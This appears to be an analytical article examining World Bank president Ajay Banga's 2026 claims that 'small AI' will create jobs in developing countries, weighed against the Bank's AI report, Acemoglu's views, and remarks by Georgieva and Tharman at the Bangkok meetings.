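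Governments find it hard to give up phone taxes. Gill said that Sub-Saharan Africa has high public debt as it faces its largest generation of young job seekers, so a finance minister who cuts the tax on data has to find the money elsewhere or spend less, perhaps on schools. Banga acknowledged that governments have competing priorities and said the Bank's role was to make such tradeoffs visible, then offer money and advice. That may help a government that hasn't thought about the tax's effects, but it may help less where the government simply needs the revenue.

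Christine Tan, the journalist interviewing him, objected that small AI needs power too, and some 600 million Africans have no electricity. Banga agreed. He said that talk of digitization changing Africa makes him laugh for that reason, and that infrastructure has to come first. He said "you change everything" if the Bank could connect 300 million people by 2030.

That answer is consistent, but it makes small AI further off than his stories suggest. Even if the Bank meets its target, about half of those now without electricity would still lack it, before counting population growth. Small AI does have an advantage here, because people can charge a phone at a shop or from a small solar panel, and an app that works offline doesn't need a constant signal. A clinic that runs AI on its own computer, as in Banga's Indonesian example, needs a steadier power supply.

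### Profit, productivity and hiring

Tan said companies usually invest in technology to become more efficient and cut costs, and asked how Banga could get them to use AI to create jobs. He answered that nobody can persuade the private sector to do something that doesn't meet its investors' needs. Some investors have charitable or social aims, he said, but on the whole "capital cares about the right return". According to the World Bank transcript, he concluded that the argument to companies should be about how AI can raise productivity, not about jobs versus no jobs.

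This realistically explains why companies would adopt AI, but not why they would hire. India's outsourcing firms seem to have increased their sales while hiring more slowly, and their investors had no obvious reason to object. When Tan asked whether companies were listening, Banga said that in emerging markets they absolutely were. But his example was the president of Egypt. Banga had told him that the country needs 50 million jobs in 10 to 15 years.

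Besides insuring investors, the Bank lends in local currency and sometimes agrees to take the first losses on a project. In October, Banga told CNBC that the Bank had mobilized $112 billion last year, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank’s Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets*. His goal is $500 billion of private capital. The Bank's support makes investment more attractive regardless of how many people a project employs. Offering better terms to projects that create more jobs would give companies a financial reason to hire more people, but Banga didn't propose this in any of the three conversations.

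Banga described a plan for small businesses, which by his figures create about 80 percent of private-sector jobs. In Egypt, for example, the government and the World Bank would each put $50 million into centers for entrepreneurs, and a venture capitalist would choose which businesses to back with $200,000 each, half of it as a grant. The $100 million would fund at most 500 businesses. Even if every one grew as big as the Kenyan mango company, which would be an extraordinary success for the fund, they would employ 30,000 people, less than a thousandth of the jobs Egypt needs.

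Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who appeared with Banga in June, was less willing to leave the matter to investors. Speaking about the United States, she said businesses have every incentive to "hit the layoff button and figure it out later", and that government should change those incentives so that companies move workers into new roles. She also argued that layoffs that look profitable for one company could hurt all companies if they led to a deep recession or political unrest. Banga's appeal to returns can't prevent that wider damage, because each company's return doesn't reflect it.

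Acemoglu's objection goes further, because he doubts that raising workers' productivity is enough even when they keep their jobs. He distinguished several effects that technology can have:

- Automation takes over tasks from workers. It can also increase demand for the tasks that remain, so wages and employment may go up or down, but workers' share of income falls.
- A better tool, such as a better hammer, lets workers do more of what they already do. This makes their work more abundant and, unless demand keeps up, cheaper.
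- Some technology creates new tasks for workers, which raises demand for their skills. Acemoglu calls this "pro-worker".
- Other technology lets less specialized workers do what only experts could do before, as when a nurse takes on some of a doctor's work. Some doctors lose out, but nurses gain.

Acemoglu's warning about better tools applies directly to Banga's defense of small AI as a "productivity enhancer", and resembles the risk that bigger harvests will push down crop prices. His example was satellite navigation, which let London minicab drivers compete with black-cab drivers who knew the streets by heart. That example is less gloomy than he made it sound, since the minicab drivers and their passengers presumably benefited.

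Small AI looks better under his last category. An app that lets a nurse recognize a worrying rash, or a farmer identify a plant disease, gives them expert knowledge they lacked. Acemoglu thinks this kind of technology could be a boon to developing countries, which have many capable workers on low pay. He and Banga would probably like many of the same tools, but they disagree about whether investors will fund them. Acemoglu said that the leading AI companies are mostly pursuing automation, and that the countries most in need of jobs have almost no say in this, with India a partial exception.

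Acemoglu also said that staying away from AI would not protect anyone. If the leading companies keep focusing on automation, a country with poor digital infrastructure would miss the modest productivity gains and still lose work to automated competitors abroad. He argued that the best outcome requires both pro-worker AI from those companies and good domestic infrastructure. Banga's program deals with the infrastructure. Acemoglu insisted that people can redirect AI, but his keynote gave few details of which taxes, subsidies or rules would do it.

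Banga has made one proposal that would steer technology in roughly this way. In Singapore he said he wanted to create a center there where local talent would build small AI for emerging markets, and that he would discuss it with the prime minister later that day and with ministers the next. There would be little need for such a center if private companies were already building enough of these tools.

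Singapore seemed a natural partner. In June its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country should become a hub for applying AI rather than a developer of frontier models, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026). But Wong's main reason was a shortage of workers, so tools designed for Singapore's needs might save labor, which poorer countries have in abundance. The Bank also had a model to follow in the center for digital technology and AI it had opened with South Korea in December 2025, which it said would promote job creation (World Bank, 2025). The Singapore center has apparently not been announced since Banga proposed it, though talks may be continuing in private.

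## The World Bank's AI report and the Bangkok meetings, August to December 2026

Banga had argued mostly from examples, but in 2026 the World Bank's researchers devoted their flagship annual study, the World Development Report, to AI. Bank staff and outside contributors wrote the report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries a disclaimer that its findings don't necessarily reflect the views of the Bank or its member governments. It supports Banga's view of job displacement so far, but is more cautious than he is about how much developing countries will gain.

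### Exposure, displacement and use

The researchers find that AI could help with or take over a smaller share of jobs in developing countries than in rich ones. Generative AI is best suited to jobs that mostly involve thinking, reading and writing, and poorer countries have fewer of these. The researchers also find that ChatGPT displaced workers much more in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones. In developing countries, employment has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

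That last finding is good news for Banga, and it concerns exposure to AI in general, not just small AI. But the exposed sectors may have been growing anyway, and a sector can add staff while hiring fewer beginners. The researchers single out South Asia as a place where generative AI is already reshaping jobs, especially in firms with global connections. These firms probably include the outsourcing companies whose slower hiring Ohnsorge described.

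The World Bank's researchers note that most measures of exposure are built in similar ways and give similar results. The broad pattern therefore doesn't depend much on which measure they choose, although similar measures could share the same blind spots, such as physical work. The researchers warn that AI's impact will depend on how fast firms adopt it and whether its abilities spread to manual tasks. If robots become cheap and capable enough for farms and building sites, workers whose jobs have low exposure today will have little protection.

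Low exposure also limits how much workers gain from AI. If exposure and use stay at current levels, the researchers expect AI to raise productivity much less in developing countries than in rich ones. A farm laborer whose work a chatbot can't do also gets little help from one. This is probably the best reason for Banga's interest in small AI, since a tool that diagnoses crop problems can help someone whose job is rated as barely exposed to language models.

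The findings on use are harder to reconcile. The researchers say the share of firms using AI in developing countries has risen sharply and caught up with the American share, but also that these countries still lag and that lower exposure explains only part of the lag. The gaps are wider for more complex uses and between small and large firms. A likely explanation is that many firms now use AI for simple tasks, while far fewer have built it into their operations.

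Businesses use AI to summarize information, write, translate, deal with customers and develop software, among other tasks. Large language models do all of these, so big AI has probably reached many offices in countries that could never build it. Banga's division between big AI for rich countries and small AI for poor ones doesn't describe how firms already work, though he is right that few countries can produce frontier systems, and the researchers agree.

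### Small AI in the report

The World Bank's report advises developing countries to "adopt and adapt, then advance". Adopting means using existing AI, adapting means fitting it to local languages and conditions, and advancing means extending the frontier of the technology. Most countries can benefit substantially without advancing, and the first two steps cost far less than building AI from scratch. This advice is close to Banga's position, and the report includes a short chapter on small AI.

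Governments in lower-income countries already rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which estimates things such as coming rainfall rather than composing text. At Columbia University in October, Banga described small AI as "predictive tools" for farming, education and healthcare, IANS reported. But the World Bank's researchers also describe a farm advice platform that uses generative AI. A tool that lets an illiterate farmer speak to her phone and get an answer in her own language may well rely partly on a large model. The term "small AI" seems to describe what a tool costs and does more than the technology behind it.

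The report is much more cautious than Banga about healthcare. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in healthcare measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, and few AI health interventions have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. The researchers treat tuberculosis screening, which the Bank had promoted as a success for small AI, as a case where cost-effectiveness and ease of expansion conflict. An app for identifying rashes could still be useful, but health ministries have very little evidence to help them decide whether to buy one.

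The researchers also point out that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and that in low-income countries many people don't have even a basic phone. A basic phone can receive a rain forecast by text message, but it can't run an app that examines a photograph. Banga's farmer in Uttar Pradesh is therefore better equipped than many of the people Banga wants to reach.

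The report's policy advice covers three roles for government:

- As enablers, governments should first provide the basics that AI depends on, such as electricity, internet access and skills. Adapting AI also requires digital foundations, and the researchers stress that not everything can happen at once.
- As users, they should choose AI that fits the problem and that the agency can keep running, then train staff, improve data and monitor results.
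- As regulators, they should start by checking which existing laws already apply to AI, then close the gaps and make sure they can enforce the rules.

The first role closely matches Banga's pillar of physical and human infrastructure. The researchers also want governments to upgrade social safety nets as AI changes work, because few workers in developing countries have social insurance. Banga has said little about safety nets in his case for small AI, which is understandable if small AI eliminates no jobs. But they would matter to a call-center worker in Manila who loses her job to big AI.

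The researchers also warn that today's favorable conditions may not last. Local developers depend on open models, which outsiders can download and modify, to adapt AI cheaply. The share of notable new AI models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, though this doesn't mean that open models are scarce.

### One-third, single digits and zero

At Columbia, Banga said that large language models could affect one-third of jobs in the developed world, but that the share in a middle-income country is "in the single digits". He added, "By the time you get to a low income country, it's zero."

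These figures are much lower than those of Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank's sister institution. At Davos in January she called AI a "tsunami hitting the labour market" and said it would affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and around 40 percent worldwide. Business Today's *AI ‘tsunami’ will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026) explained that by "affected" she meant enhanced, eliminated or transformed, so her figures were not forecasts of job losses. She said about one in ten jobs in advanced economies had already been enhanced, often with higher pay.

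| Who | What the figure counts | Rich countries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banga, October 2026 | Jobs that large language models could affect | One-third | Single digits in middle-income countries, zero in low-income ones |
| Georgieva, January 2026 | Jobs that AI will enhance, eliminate or transform | 60% | About 40% worldwide, including rich countries |
| World Bank study of South Asia, October 2025 | All exposed jobs | Not covered | 22% in South Asia |
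| The same study | Exposed jobs with low complementarity | Not covered | 7% in South Asia |

Banga's "single digits" matches the Bank's own figure for South Asia only if he meant jobs at risk of displacement. His wording suggests he meant every job that AI could affect, and the Bank's figure for those is 22 percent, though it depends on the study's cutoff for which jobs to count. The comparison is fair because most South Asians live in middle-income countries.

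Zero can't be literally true, because low-income countries also have accountants, clerks and translators. The World Bank's researchers find that generative AI could automate or assist with more tasks in public administration than in other sectors, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Governments may be slow to dismiss staff, but they can stop replacing those who leave. "Close to zero so far" would be easier to defend, because so few people in the poorest countries are online.

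Banga again said this was because few emerging markets have what large models need. That limits who can run a model, but it doesn't protect everyone whose work a model can do. A company in London can replace a freelance translator in a low-income country with a model even if that country has no data centers.

### "Possible" but not proven

On October 12, a week after news of the Columbia talk, Banga, Georgieva and Tharman spoke on a panel called "Small AI: More and Better Jobs" as the Annual Meetings opened in Bangkok. Banga said that job losses from AI were possible but not proven, though press accounts in translation disagree about which losses he meant. In ThaiPublica's version, he was responding to worries about large language models. Lenta.ru's *Глава Всемирного банка оценил угрозу массовых увольнений из-за ИИ* (2026), which relied on the Russian news agency TASS, applied the remark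 to mass layoffs in emerging markets.

He was not talking about small AI in either version, so he did not retract his Davos claim that it has no negative consequences for jobs. The Russian version would be the greater concession, because it would mean that he now saw mass layoffs in developing countries as a real possibility. That would be hard to reconcile with the single-digit and zero figures from the previous week. The Thai version fits his other statements better, since he had long treated large models as a threat mainly to rich countries.

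At the meetings he also said that developing economies might face a greater risk from adopting AI too slowly to create new jobs than from losing jobs to it, according to China Daily's *AI can help bridge digital gap* (2026). He urged policymakers to collect data and study labor markets to learn how AI affects employment, particularly in low-income countries, where he said the impact was only beginning to emerge. This was good advice, and more careful than his figure of zero, because governments that don't yet know the effect can't rule out job losses from either small or big AI.

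Banga hoped that emerging markets would use small AI as widely as possible over the next five years, according to the Thai newswire RYT9. He gave no figures for users or jobs. Wide use could be a poor measure of success, especially in healthcare, where the Bank's researchers find few tools ready to expand. Georgieva hoped that AI would take over work people don't want to do, and Tharman hoped that it would not widen the gap between developing and developed countries.

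The clinic story also changed again. The nurse's clinic had shared a doctor with ten others in the Singapore version, but Bangkokbiznews' *World bank-IMF ชู ‘จ้างงาน’ วาระโลก หนุนพลัง AI พลิกโฉมเศรษฐกิจโลก* (2026) reports that it shared one with 20 others in the Bangkok version. The new number is illustrative, but it means each doctor covers nearly twice as many clinics, 21 instead of 11. As with the farm advisers, the effect on jobs depends on whether the service grows as fast as the number of clinics per doctor.

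### More jobs serving coffee

Georgieva repeated the 40 percent figure in Bangkok. According to Bangkokbiznews, she said AI was changing the demand for labor more than reducing it, with more high-skilled work and low-paid service work and less routine work in between. She wanted governments to study how the labor market was changing, reform education around lifelong learning, and prepare their budgets for capital replacing some labor. A government that relies on taxing wages would lose revenue as more people needed support.

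RYT9 reported that she estimated AI could add 0.5 to 1 percent to GDP in developed countries and 0.2 to 0.8 percent in emerging ones. The newswire attributed these gains to small AI, but the figures presumably cover AI in general. Either way, the lower range for emerging economies is consistent with the view of the Bank's researchers that poorer countries stand to gain less.

At another panel on October 16, Georgieva described three trends from an IMF study, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. She said that about 10 percent of jobs might be transformed or newly created, that repetitive work would disappear, and that people who profit from the investment boom would spend money on services, creating jobs there. She called the net effect positive but acknowledged that "services don't pay a lot". She said young people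 who would once have gone into routine professional jobs were now serving coffee, which was not what they aspired to.

Bangkokbiznews used a very different 10 percent figure in a headline the same week, reporting that the IMF expected AI to cut demand for labor by 10 percent while developing Asia needed 150 million new jobs within ten years. The two 10 percent figures may come from different estimates, or the headline may have garbled one of them. Georgieva's reported remarks support a shift in the kind of work available more than a large fall in the amount.

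That shift could be serious for developing countries even if the net effect is positive. A graduate in Dhaka who sells snacks because she can't find an office job still counts as employed, so AI could harm workers in these countries without raising unemployment.

### Tharman on first jobs

Tharman was the most worried of the three about growth without good jobs. Tham (2026) reported in *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* that he sees growth as still essential but no longer enough, because China and India are growing quite well but creating few jobs. He warned that AI would widen this gap between growth and jobs if governments were too passive. India is the better example, since China's aging population makes its weak job creation harder to interpret.

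In April 2025 he had said nobody could know whether AI would mainly displace workers or help them. Now he pointed to evidence that employers were hiring fewer people for their first jobs. "It's clearest in the most AI-exposed sectors, the tech companies themselves," he said, according to AsiaOne's *'Don't fixate on one model'* (2026). He also saw the decline in hiring spreading in the United States and elsewhere. A graduate who waits a year for a job then competes with the next year's graduates, and loses skills and trust in the future.

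Tharman wanted governments to give companies incentives to hire new graduates at all times, not just in a crisis. He also wanted universities to include much more work experience. This goes beyond Banga's approach, which relies on companies hiring when it is profitable. It is closer to the proposal from the Center for Global Development's critic, who wanted governments to auction job subsidies. With such incentives, governments usually end up paying for some people whom companies would have hired anyway. Singapore can afford some waste, but a heavily indebted African government would find it harder, and most young people in such countries are not graduates.

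He was more hopeful about one-person companies, which use AI to reach customers and expertise that once required a larger firm. Tham reported that a service alliance in China's Zhejiang province gives them shared access to computing power, AI models and professional services. Banga's broad definition of a job would include their owners. But in the Kenyan trial, the AI adviser seemed to help stronger business owners and hurt weaker ones, so access to AI may not be enough for people who start a business because they can't find a job.

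### The plenary speech

AI was a secondary topic in Banga's speech to finance ministers and central bankers on October 16. He spoke first about the Bank's reforms, its jobs strategy and private capital, then introduced AI by saying, "Technology amplifies that work." He said that big AI's needs put frontier models "beyond many developing countries' immediate reach", and presented practical, small AI as the alternative. He had made this argument before, but he put it more carefully here than at Columbia.

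Banga's figures showed that the private capital the Bank mobilized had tripled in three years to $112 billion, but had stayed at roughly $3 billion in low-income countries, less than 3 percent of the total. He acknowledged this problem and said that the way forward in those countries was through small businesses. At the panel he had said that the private sector generates 75 to 85 percent of jobs in any country, according to IANS's *Banga to set out World Bank's jobs-first vision at annual meetings* (2026). If so, countries that attract almost no private investment will struggle to create jobs whether or not AI displaces workers.

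Banga sounded more confident on CNBC on October 27, when he called the availability of capital "not really an issue", EconoTimes reported. He was comparing projects in emerging markets with large AI projects in rich countries, where investors were more hesitant. Capital may not be an issue in India or Brazil, but his own figures show that it is in the poorest countries.

### Guardrails for frontier AI

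On the day of Banga's speech, Georgieva compared AI development to a Formula 1 race without barriers to protect the spectators. Without safeguards, she said, "the risks may exceed the opportunities". According to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), she favored industry self-regulation because she thought governments were badly placed to oversee such a fast-changing technology, but she also wanted public engagement and a role for countries with large AI sectors or a place in the supply chain.

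Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wanted stricter rules than she did. He told the same panel that safety testing should not be completely voluntary and that companies could not make these decisions alone. He found it remarkable that his children's toys faced more regulation than the "literal superintelligence" he worked on, Kurtenbach reported. The World Bank's researchers consider voluntary standards a powerful start but also say that market forces may not be enough.

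Georgieva's list of participants would leave out many of the Bank's poorer borrowers unless they supplied minerals or parts. The Bank's researchers argue that international cooperation gives developing countries more leverage than they have alone. Banga would be an obvious person to make that case, but he apparently took no position on the safety or regulation of frontier AI in his reported remarks at Columbia or on the Bangkok panel. In the plenary speech, he discussed what it takes to run big AI. The closest he had come to taking a position was in May, when he predicted that governments would treat data as a matter of national security.

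His reticence is understandable, since the Bank doesn't regulate AI companies and many of them are based in the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder. But businesses in developing countries increasingly use these companies' models, and a failure or misuse of a frontier system could harm people in countries that had no say in how it was built.
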